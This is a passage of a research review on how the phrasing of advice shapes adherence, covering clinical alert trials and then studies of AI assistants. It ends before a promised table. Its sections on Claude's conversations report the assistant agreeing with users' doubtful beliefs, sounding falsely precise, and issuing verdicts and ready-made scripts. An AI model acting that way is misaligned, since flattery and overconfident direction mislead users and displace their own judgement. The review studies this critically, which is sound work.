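The results supported overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Suppose a clinician who gets one reminder per visit accepts 30% of them, and this relationship is causal:

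| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Number accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.41 |

A fourth reminder would then slightly reduce the total number accepted. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders per visit. The relationship may not be causal, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than varying the number of reminders experimentally. Other research they cite found no link between the number of alerts and the proportion overridden.

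Repetition also seemed to reduce acceptance of reminders, which was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that were repeats. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated an earlier one for the same clinician and patient within a year.

The evidence for desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. But in an earlier study of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

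Many alerts are also unhelpful. *A randomized trial of the effectiveness of on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision support* attributes the vast majority of ignored alerts to clinical irrelevance. A doctor who has dismissed 20 pointless warnings about kidney function has some reason to dismiss the next one unread, however well it is worded.

### Money, quality or policy

NYU's passive tobacco alert appeared when a clinician opened the chart of a smoker who had received no counselling in the previous three months. Austrian and colleagues wrote three new versions. One described the extra revenue a doctor could earn by counselling the patient, and came with billing tools. Another presented counselling as part of high-quality care. The third appealed to a rule and said that the institution's policies and expectations called for counselling.

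The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to these versions. In a second round, they added pictures to each message. In the third, all the practices received the money message, with different pictures or none. The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the published counts.

| Practices | Before the trial | Round 1 | Round 2, with pictures | Round 3, money message for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
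| Group A | 26.5% | 26.8% (money) | 24.5% (money) | 23.6% |
| Group B | 20.5% | 20.8% (quality) | 19.0% (quality) | 18.1% |
| Group C | 21.3% | 25.5% (policy) | 24.4% (policy) | 20.2% |

The groups already differed before the trial, so Austrian and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for differences between practices. In the first round, the odds ratio for acceptance relative to the policy version was 0.89 for the money version (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.67) and 0.90 for the quality version (0.50 to 1.63). Neither difference was statistically significant.

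These intervals are very wide. If clinicians accept the policy version 25% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.48 means they would accept the money version about 14% of the time, and an odds ratio of 1.67 means about 36%. A hospital would care about much smaller differences than these, so the trial can't show that the three messages work equally well.

Although the alert appeared 26,975 times in the first round, the results are imprecise because clinicians in the same practice tend to behave alike. A thousand alerts in one practice therefore provide much less information than one alert in each of 1,000 practices. The interval for the money version is about nine times as wide, on the logarithmic scale, as it would be if every alert had led to an independent decision.

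The table also offers weak evidence that the policy message increased acceptance. Acceptance in group C rose by about four percentage points when that message began and fell by about four when the money message replaced it. The other two groups changed by less than one point each time. However, NYU combined and removed some practices during the trial, so acceptance may have changed for reasons unrelated to wording. A new trial with more stable groups could test whether the policy message has this effect.

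No group kept the original alert during the trial, so it is hard to tell whether any of the new messages improved on it. Acceptance is also harder to interpret for the money version, because a reminder about billing might encourage doctors to document counselling they would have given anyway. This would count as acceptance without any change in care.

### Permission to order a vaccine

Interviews with nurses suggested a problem with the flu alert. Some believed they weren't allowed to order the vaccine themselves, or that a doctor had to countersign the order. Austrian and colleagues therefore tested a version with a simpler heading and the words "RN to order. Per Protocol; no cosign required", where RN stands for registered nurse.

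Besides changing the tone, the new wording gave nurses information they needed, but the alert fired almost as often. The old version fired 23.6 times per patient per day and the new one 23.1 times (p = 0.52). The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.8 firings for the difference, so the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about two firings to an increase of about one. Unlike the tobacco trial, this experiment rules out a large effect on firings.

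The trial may have underestimated the effect of the wording, though. The researchers randomised patients rather than nurses, so the same nurse could see both versions on one day. A nurse who learned from the new version that she could order the vaccine would still know this when the old version appeared for the next patient.

Austrian and colleagues then found that nurses did not realise that if they dismissed the alert without acting, it would return the next time they saved a form. The third version had no dismiss button, so nurses had to choose a reason for not ordering or click "accept", which now placed the order automatically. Firings fell to 8.4 per patient per day. A fourth version let nurses postpone the alert and no longer fired in units such as the recovery room after surgery, and firings fell to 7.3.

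These later comparisons were not randomised. The third version ran from September to December and the wording trial from February to April, but the difference in season alone is unlikely to explain a 64% fall.

The redesign spared nurses many interruptions, but there is no sign that it led to more flu vaccinations. The vaccination compliance rate when patients left hospital was 90.8% during the wording trial, 87.7% with the third version of the alert and 89.0% with the fourth.

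Automatic orders are one example of a default, an action that happens unless someone chooses otherwise. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (2023) reviewed 18 studies covering 24 attempts to influence hospital staff without interruptive alerts. Nineteen of the attempts improved care, and the most common method was to change a default. Only one of the studies had a low risk of bias, so the true success rate is probably lower.

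### Alerts that are harder to miss or dismiss

Making alerts more visible may help if clinicians don't read them. Hendrix, Downs and Carroll (2015), in *Pediatricians’ Responses to Printed Clinical Reminders*, tried yellow highlighting in four children's clinics in Indianapolis, where doctors received up to six prompts on a printed sheet. The study tested seven prompts, each highlighted in two of the clinics and not in the other two.

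Doctors responded to 62% of the highlighted prompts and 61% of the plain ones. With 2,237 printed prompts, the trial could probably have detected a difference of about five or six percentage points. Highlighting also made no difference to the response rate for four urgent prompts about abuse, domestic violence, depression and suicide. Doctors responded to 59% of these both during the trial and in the year before, when the prompts were plain.

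Two of the seven prompts did show large differences, in opposite directions. Doctors responded less often to a prompt about burns when it was highlighted (44% against 66%) and more often to one about brushing teeth (72% against 58%). The highlighted and unhighlighted versions of each prompt were used at different clinics, so local habits could explain both results. The prompts were also on paper, and colour might work differently on a screen.

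Requiring a response did not help either. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied hospital orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to a commercial passive alert or a custom alert that they had to answer. The desired response was for clinicians not to reorder the drug that had triggered the alert.

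Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the custom alerts and 28% of the passive ones. The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22 with the custom alert, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.16. Given the 28% for passive alerts, that interval corresponds to a desired response rate of about 15% to 35% for the custom alert. The extra click may therefore have had a modest benefit, but it clearly did not change prescribing much.

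A nearly hard stop had a much larger effect in another trial of almost 2,000 clinicians, described by Penn Medicine. The alert concerned warfarin and an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of the nearly hard stops, compared with 13.5% of alerts under the existing procedure. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients in the nearly hard stop group had delays in treatment they needed. Blocking an order changes what doctors do even when they have good reasons to disagree with the alert, so it can cause the same kind of harm as overreliance.

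An alert can also require "accountable justification", which means that a clinician who rejects the advice must type a reason that colleagues can read in the patient's record. Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* that this slows the decision and makes the discouraged action seem unusual. Doctors may also worry about what colleagues will think of a poor reason.

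Justification prompts reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for coughs, colds and similar infections in a large trial published in 2016. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* (2024), a review of research in primary care, also found more appropriate prescribing with these prompts than with alerts that only suggested alternatives. The benefit may depend on keeping the prompt in place. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that a year after the 18-month trial ended, clinicians who had used justification prompts no longer did significantly better than the control group, while those who had received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers still did.

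The reasons clinicians type are often uninformative. Brown and colleagues collected 560 reasons typed in response to alerts about opioids, risky drug combinations and unnecessary tests. They averaged 29 characters, and some were as short as "discussed". Three doctors reviewed them and judged 65% to be of uncertain clinical appropriateness. In more than a third of cases the clinician gave no reason, and the software wrote "No justification was given" in the record. If these prompts work, they probably work by making clinicians reconsider before they order, since the written reasons rarely show whether the order was right.

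### When the alert appears and what it proposes

The NUDGE-EHR trial in Massachusetts tested the wording of alerts together with other features. It aimed to reduce long-term use of sedatives and sleeping pills among patients aged 65 or over. *Rationale and design of the Novel Uses of adaptive Designs to Guide…* (Lauffenburger, Isaac and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 kinds of alert and a group with no new alert. Two of the alerts used simplified language for the risks and the recommended action. Two others described the risks in terms of clinical guidelines and published evidence, instead of giving numbers as the standard version did.

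In the first stage, each alert went to only eight clinicians, and the researchers then chose the five most promising alerts for a second stage. *Impact of behavioral science-based electronic health record tools on deprescribing* (Lauffenburger, 2026) lists the five. One used simplified language, and neither of the guideline versions was chosen. But the standard alert with numerical risks was also chosen, so an alert did not need simple language to do well. With so few clinicians per alert, the first stage could easily have missed small differences between wordings.

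The results for timing were more consistent. All five chosen alerts appeared when the clinician opened the record for a visit, and no alert that appeared only when the clinician ordered a drug was chosen. By the time a doctor orders a sleeping pill, she has usually discussed it with the patient and would have to reopen that conversation to change the plan.

The researchers tested two of the five alerts in a second trial at a different health system. Neither was the one with simplified language. In *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults* (2026), 201 primary care doctors received one of the two alerts or none. One alert first asked doctors to discuss the drug's risks with the patient, then encouraged them to reduce or stop the drug at the next visit. The other encouraged them to reduce or stop it at the first visit and sent a reminder four weeks later. Doctors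 reduced or stopped at least one drug for 36.8% of patients with the two-step alert, 34.3% with the reminder and 26.8% with no alert.

This is good evidence that a well-designed alert can change prescribing, but it doesn't show whether phrasing matters, because no group received the same alert in different words. The alerts also had no significant effect on the total amount of medication prescribed.

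Similar projects have been less successful. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, describe alerts and other prompts meant to reduce the use of diabetes drugs in older adults. These showed a modest benefit in a pilot and none in a large randomised trial.

An experiment suggests that offering more than one alternative could help. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (2025), Altinger, Maher and colleagues gave 402 American doctors two written cases. In one, a doctor was about to prescribe an opioid for back pain when an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug. In the other, the doctor was about to refer a patient with hip pain to a surgeon and could also try a new anti-inflammatory. Some doctors saw one anti-inflammatory and others two or more.

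| Case | One alternative offered | Two or more offered |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid for back pain | 30.5% chose an alternative | 56.4% |
| Surgery for hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Both cases together | 44.0% | 62.1% |

The adjusted odds ratio was 1.90 (1.09 to 3.30). A longer list may simply be more likely to include a drug the doctor likes. It would also attract more random choices. If doctors had picked at random in the back pain case, 67% would have chosen an alternative when offered two, 75% when offered three and 80% when offered four. The actual figures were 55%, 59% and 55%, so random choice does not explain the whole pattern well.

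The effect could be much smaller in a hospital. The doctors in this experiment answered an online survey, with no patient waiting and no other alerts on the screen. The researchers also chose drugs with similar benefits and risks and told the doctors there was no single right answer.

### Why a real effect can fade

A real wording effect in an experiment can go undetected on a ward, where clinicians may not read the message at all. Participants in the crisis hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues read eight short cases and had nothing else to do. Healthcare Innovation's *Research* (2021) reports on a project to reduce the use of drugs linked to dementia in which the vast majority of alerts went unread. Too few clinicians engaged with the alerts for the researchers to tell whether the approach worked.

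Suppose changing "consider" to "should" raises adherence by ten percentage points among doctors who read an alert. If doctors read only 20% of alerts, the average effect is two points. If half of the alerts they read are irrelevant and they reject those whatever the wording, the average effect falls to one point. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so a trial would need about 100 times as many independent decisions to detect a one-point effect as a ten-point effect.

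Repetition probably weakens the effect of wording further. A nurse who sees the same box many times a day can recognise it by its shape and position and click without reading it. Fixed phrases such as the guideline verbs "offer" and "consider" would then lose whatever meaning they had on first reading.

Removing the dismiss button or blocking an order affects even clinicians who haven't read the alert. This may be why those changes had large effects while new wording and highlighting did not. It also makes the changes riskier when the alert is wrong.

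### What carries over to an assistant

A doctor who asks a conversational assistant about a dose has chosen to stop and read the answer. The answer addresses her own question, so it is more likely to be relevant than an alert that fires for every patient with a low test result. Wording may therefore still matter in conversation even though its effects in alerts are weak. In this respect, experiments with attentive volunteers may be a better guide to assistants than the NYU trials.

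An AI assistant's advice is more like an alert when the doctor hasn't asked for it. If the assistant interrupts a doctor writing a prescription with a warning about the patient's kidneys, she may treat the message as one more alert. Waiting for a question wouldn't solve this, because a doctor who hasn't noticed the kidney test result won't ask about it.

Repetition can be a problem even in answers that people request. If every reply ends with the same advice to consult a specialist, users may learn to skip it, even when it matters. Long lists of recommendations might have a similar effect to several reminders in one visit, but Ancker and colleagues' results come from alerts, so the 30% figure may not apply to chat.

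An assistant that only writes text has no dismiss button to remove and cannot block an order. But if an assistant can act on the user's behalf, and it prepares a prescription for half the dose and asks the doctor to approve it, that order becomes the default, as the vaccine order did in the third version of the flu alert. The doctor could then approve a wrong dose with one click, without reading the assistant's advice.

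Accountable justification would also need adapting. An assistant could ask why a doctor rejects its advice and respond to the reason, which an ordinary alert can't do. But if the conversation is private, the doctor doesn't have to answer to colleagues, and that social pressure may be part of why the method works.

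## How assistants phrase advice now

Researchers choose how an assistant words its advice in an experiment, but in ordinary use its habits depend on its training and on what people ask it to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful habits in almost 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025.

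The researchers looked for conversations that might lead people to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They called this risk "disempowerment potential". Some of the behaviour they found is a matter of phrasing, such as telling people what to do and sounding too sure.

### Verdicts, scripts and commands

To protect privacy, software read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. It also summarised what Claude and the user did, and the researchers grouped similar summaries to see which behaviours were common.

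| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe | Severe | Most common behaviour by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 208 | 1 in 1,300 | Agreeing with the user's doubtful beliefs, then false precision |
| Value judgements | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2,100 | Judging people's character, then prescriptive advice |
| Actions | 1 in 114 | 1 in 6,000 | Writing complete scripts for the user to send or say |

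In one group of conversations about relationships, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and gave advice such as "you must leave" and "block them". In conversations that could distort users' actions, it sometimes used imperatives such as "send this" and "do this now", but it wrote complete scripts more often. A model generated these quotations as illustrations, and they may not match any real chat exactly.

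These figures do not show how often Claude gives commands. The study would not have counted a recipe, for example, even though recipes consist mostly of imperatives. The scale for actions also depends heavily on the user's behaviour. Someone who asked "What should I do?" at every turn could get a high rating even if Claude always replied "You could...". Wording mattered more directly on the scale for beliefs, because the classifier's instructions listed "definitely", "guaranteed" and exact probabilities as warning signs when the facts were uncertain.

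Rates also differed widely between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one scale, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates how common these patterns are when people want personal advice.

### How reliable the labels are

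Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against one person's ratings of 50 conversations, chosen to include many that looked serious. The classifier matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This level of agreement is good enough to show broad patterns, but not to measure rare events precisely.

The severe rating for beliefs, for example, went to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the first filter. If the classifier wrongly gave that rating to 0.5% of the filtered conversations, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. A check of 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. In a separate test, the first filter made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have marked as moderate or severe on at least one of its scales.

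The classifier made some obvious mistakes. One of its other scales measured whether users treated Claude as an authority, for instance by calling it "Master", but the second most common type of conversation it flagged was the reverse, in which users demanded that Claude call them "Master". The classifier also used Claude models to judge conversations with Claude, so it may have missed habits they share.

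### What users reward

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 conversations in which users had given Claude's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations that the classifier rated moderate or severe on any of the three scales received a higher share of thumbs up than average, across topics. Such conversations also became more common over the year, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

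Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, for example when they sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". This is unsurprising, because regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

The ratings do not show that people prefer commands, because few users rate their conversations, each rating covers a whole conversation, and no one knows how the same user would have rated a gentler answer. Anthropic also points out that users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and Claude complied.

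Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. If people like being told what to do, this training could make assistants more directive. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and another model judged whether each answer supported disempowerment. The judge's instructions gave "You should definitely leave this relationship" as an example of directive guidance. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest made little difference to how often the chosen answers supported disempowerment.

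The researchers also published four pairs of answers in which the preference model favoured the more directive one. In one conversation, a tired user who hadn't eaten wrote "just decide for me". The answer that began "Stop the report. Go eat something immediately" scored 0.84. The other gave much the same advice but added that the user knew their own body and work better than the assistant did, and scored −0.14. The researchers chose these pairs to illustrate the problem, so the pairs don't show how often it happens.

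This example also shows why the label is debatable. The user asked for a decision about lunch, and a plain instruction seems a reasonable reply. Sharma and colleagues found that the judge sometimes gave different labels to answers with identical advice only because one included a phrase such as "but you know best", which suggests that the label partly measures politeness.

### How many people follow personal advice

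The Claude study could rarely show what people did after a conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked participants directly. They recruited 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

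People followed advice on serious matters too. Among those who had discussed the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. The rate was also above 60% for advice that another model classified as high-stakes because it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

Participants reported their own adherence, and some who didn't follow the advice may have said they did because they thought they should have. The high figure for hobbies suggests that much of the 75.6% is not specific to personal advice. The experiment also provides little evidence about overreliance, because a safety filter replaced potentially harmful messages and nobody scored whether each piece of advice was right for the person who received it.

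In one part of the trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to give specific, actionable advice to half of the people with personal issues and more general advice to the rest. The actionable advice contained slightly more suggestions, but people were not detectably more likely to follow it. The trial was large enough to detect that giving the model personal information about the user raised adherence from 73.6% to 77.7%, so the actionable instructions probably did not have a large effect, although they may not have changed the wording very much.

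Following the advice gave people no more lasting benefit than an ordinary chat. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower well-being than the control group, but two to three weeks later the difference was no longer detectable. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. People who followed advice may already have been more motivated to change their lives. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial did not test whether talking to one is better than not talking to one.

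### Why models rarely sounded unsure

If most people act on an assistant's advice, it matters whether the assistant sounds sure only when it has good reason to be. Assistants in 2023 usually didn't meet that standard. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine models from that year, including GPT-4, on four-option multiple-choice questions. When the researchers simply asked the questions, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt.

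When the researchers asked for such expressions, most models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right more often than hedged answers (53% versus 32%), but they were still wrong almost half the time.

Training on human preferences seemed to be part of the cause. Models without this training hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while models with it did the opposite. The researchers also used an openly available preference model to score the opening words of answers about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

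The difference was much smaller in the human judgements behind such models. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The researchers interpreted this as a bias against uncertainty. But people may have rejected some hedged answers for being wrong, since hedged answers were also worse in the test of the nine models. Having people compare the same answer with and without a hedge would be a fairer test.

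### Whether hedges match confidence now

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared how sure 16 models sounded with how sure they were. They measured a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agreed. Another model rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. The score for an answer was

1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

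over all its claims. Suppose an assistant flatly states a patient's test result (decisiveness 1) and always gives the same result (confidence 1). It then says "Halve the dose" just as flatly, but gives that advice in only 60% of its repeated answers. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, so the score is 0.8.

Models scored poorly without special instructions, and telling them to express uncertainty helped only a little. Instructions that prompted them to reflect on their confidence improved scores by up to 61%. Developers may therefore be able to improve an assistant's hedging without retraining it.

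A model's hedges could still be useful if it used them differently from people but consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged a model's confidence in the sentences where it used that phrase. If "probably" appeared in two sentences, and repeated answers contradicted the first 20% of the time and the second 40% of the time, the model's confidence in them would be 0.8 and 0.6, giving "probably" a value of 0.7.

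These values worked fairly well for new questions of the same type. For GPT-5, they differed from its actual confidence by 0.11 on average. When the researchers applied them to a different type of question, the average error rose to 0.26. A person who learned how much confidence "probably" signals in GPT-5's answers about history could therefore misjudge its confidence in answers about medicine.

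Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges were not necessarily more informative. It used different phrases at nearly the same level of confidence, so the meaning of each phrase was easy to predict.

Most models ranked phrases in a similar order across question types, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model. For these models, whether an answer hedges is a more dependable signal than which hedge it uses.

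These findings do not show that confident answers are correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Liu and Cohan also compared confidence with accuracy across the sets of questions. When GPT-5 used a given phrase, its confidence tended to be higher on the sets where it was more accurate (r = 0.63), so its "probably" may deserve more trust on an easy subject than on a hard one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, there was almost no relationship (r = 0.07).

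### Putting a known risk into words

Assistants sometimes have to describe a probability that other software has calculated. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on lists of 100 probabilities. For each one, the models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They also chose one of seven phrases for how certain the estimate was. A model scored 1 if it used every phrase and always in the right order.

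GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. Its choice of phrases differed from the meanings experts give them by an average of eight percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 points for most of the other models. It always chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again. This is a clear improvement on the models of 2023, although the task was easier than assessing its own knowledge.

It scored only 0.37 for the certainty of the estimate. For the kidney patient, a 20% risk of harm could come from a study of 50 patients or one of 950, and a doctor should be more willing to question the estimate from the smaller study. GPT-5.4 and the other models mostly described both kinds of estimate with phrases such as "somewhat certain".

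The test may exaggerate this weakness. Even its least certain estimates were fairly precise, with about 95% of the probabilities within 14 percentage points of the centre. "Completely uncertain" would therefore rarely have been a sensible choice, yet the scoring penalised models for leaving phrases unused. With a different measure of uncertainty, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

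In the 2026 studies, Liu and Cohan told their models to hedge when unsure, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues made theirs choose a phrase. Neither study repeated the 2023 count of how often models hedge without being asked. Their results therefore show how models can use uncertainty words, but are much weaker evidence of how often users see them.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also shape phrasing through written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which they can use to generate training examples. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, it said its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". It said they should avoid steering users with an agenda, but should also clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback when appropriate.

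These aims can conflict. If a user describes a partner who controls their money and asks whether this is normal, an assistant that gives a neutral list of perspectives avoids steering them but may withhold the criticism they need. Saying "You should leave" gives clear feedback, but the assistant is then making a value judgement on the user's behalf.

OpenAI handles conflicts by giving each rule and instruction a level of authority. Hard safety rules come first, and neither users nor developers can override them. Many other rules are defaults. For example, the model will generally insult a user who asks it to as a joke, despite a default against abuse.

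*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the level of each rule in the February 2025 version. "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, while "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" were at the user level. A user who asked for "a straight answer, no caveats" could presumably override the guideline. But readers tend to take an unhedged answer as confident, so complying could mislead them when the model is unsure. It is unclear whether an unhedged guess would break the rule against lying.

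Another rule on the list was to give information but not regulated advice. If the kidney patient asked a chatbot about their dose, this rule would seem to favour a descriptive flag, such as "At this level of kidney function the drug can build up", over "Halve the dose". That may protect the patient from a wrong instruction, but it also leaves them to work out what to do without medical training.

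Anthropic's researchers face a similar conflict. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their own values and that even a well-meaning assistant can disempower them by substituting its judgement for theirs. On their scale for value judgements, they give the best rating to conversations in which the assistant helps users clarify what matters to them. But they make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first, warning that an assistant that concentrates on empowerment could delay the help these people need.

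## Choosing the wording of a recommendation

Wording that makes people more likely to follow a recommendation helps only when the recommendation is better than what they would have chosen without it. Whether it is better depends on the system, the user and the case, so no single wording suits every recommendation.

### When higher adherence improves decisions

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two doses, one of which is right, and forms an opinion before reading the software's advice. The effect of a more forceful wording then depends on three numbers:

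- d, the share of cases in which the doctor and the software disagree
- a, the chance that the software is right when they disagree
- Δ, the increase in how often the doctor switches to the software's answer in those cases

The new wording adds dΔ switches per decision. A share a of these correct a mistake, and the remaining 1 − a replace a right answer with a wrong one. The change in accuracy is therefore

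dΔa − dΔ(1 − a) = dΔ(2a − 1)

The table works this out for 1,000 decisions, with d = 0.2 and Δ = 0.25.

| Value of a | Extra switches | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 15 | +2 points |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 30 | −1 point |

Here a is the software's accuracy in the cases where it and the doctor disagree, which can differ from its overall accuracy. If d is the share of cases where they disagree, d(2a − 1) equals the software's overall accuracy minus the doctor's, because cases in which both are right or both are wrong cancel out. Multiplying this difference by Δ, the change in how often the doctor follows the software when they disagree, gives the change in the doctor's accuracy. If the software is right 80% of the time and the doctors are right 90% of the time, a wording with Δ = 0.25 lowers the doctors' accuracy by 2.5 percentage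 points. If the same software advised patients who are right half the time, that wording would raise their accuracy by 7.5 points.

The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. If following wrong advice does harm W and rejecting right advice does harm R, more adherence reduces total harm when

a > W / (W + R)

If following wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting right advice, a must exceed 0.8. The software in the first row of the table would then do more harm than good, because its 15 new mistakes would count as 60, against 35 corrections. If rejecting right advice is four times as bad as following wrong advice, the threshold falls to 0.2. Forceful wording would then be worthwhile even in the second row, where the corrections would count as 80, against 30 new mistakes.

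This derivation assumes the wording increases switching equally for right and wrong advice. If so, the doctor and the software together can never be more accurate than the better of the two. They can exceed that accuracy only if something helps the doctor tell good advice from bad.

### Disagreements in practice

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) provides rough real-world values. It covers 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic in the United States, where doctors could see an AI system's recommendations but may not have looked at them. The doctors' decisions differed from the recommendations in 43.2% of visits. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendation higher in 20.8% of visits and the doctor's decision higher in 11.3%, so the AI did better in about 65% of the visits where quality differed. If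 a new wording made doctors switch in a quarter of those visits, care would improve in a net 2.4% of all visits. For urinary symptoms, where the AI was rated higher in 40.8% of visits and the doctor in 9.2%, the net gain would be 7.9%.

These estimates probably favour the AI. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from it, and they included employees of K Health, which developed the system and sponsored the study. The study also left out 133 visits in which the system's confidence was too low for it to give its usual recommendations.

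A new wording should be judged by the cases it could change. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first disagreed with an AI system in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these, and it was right in 96% of them. They rejected it in the other 104. Their own final diagnosis was right in 33 of those, so the AI was right in at most 71, or 68%. More forceful wording could have changed only the rejections, where the AI was right less often than it was across all disagreements.

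Advice that people find more convincing may also have little or no extra effect on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants found the AI more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

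### Improving on bad advice

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) shows how people can do better than the derivation predicts. In the study, 228 American critical care physicians read cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and five experts had already rated every option. Each physician received one type of advice and also decided one case without AI.

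| Advice | Chose a best-rated treatment | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

In a retrospective test on 6,928 patients, the system outperformed the original doctors overall but not in complex cases, which were the only kind used in the experiment. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI. Their success rate was 56.3%. It would have fallen to about 44% if they had switched equally often to good and bad advice and otherwise kept their own choice.

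The physicians seem to have adapted bad advice. They often chose a treatment one step away from a poor recommendation, for example by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the drugs. These treatments were far more likely to be among the best-rated than those further away. One physician reported thinking longer about the patient "since I felt like someone else was watching over me".

A single recommendation had a statistically significant advantage over options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.39 to 3.12). Its advantages over options to consider and over no AI were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The formats also differed in content, and none used commands, so the experiment supports naming one action but doesn't show that a forceful tone helps.

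### Four policies compared

A designer could have the assistant always suggest ("You may consider halving the dose"), always command ("Halve the dose"), report only findings, or match the strength of its wording to the evidence and the stakes.

An example with invented figures shows how they differ. Suppose users disagree with an assistant 200 times. The evidence is strong in half of these cases, where the assistant is right 90% of the time, and weak in the other half, where it is right 40% of the time. Users switch to its answer after 55% of commands, 30% of suggestions and 10% of bare findings. Under the matching policy, the assistant gives commands when the evidence is strong and findings when it is weak. The table shows the net benefit compared with no advice, counting each corrected mistake as 1.

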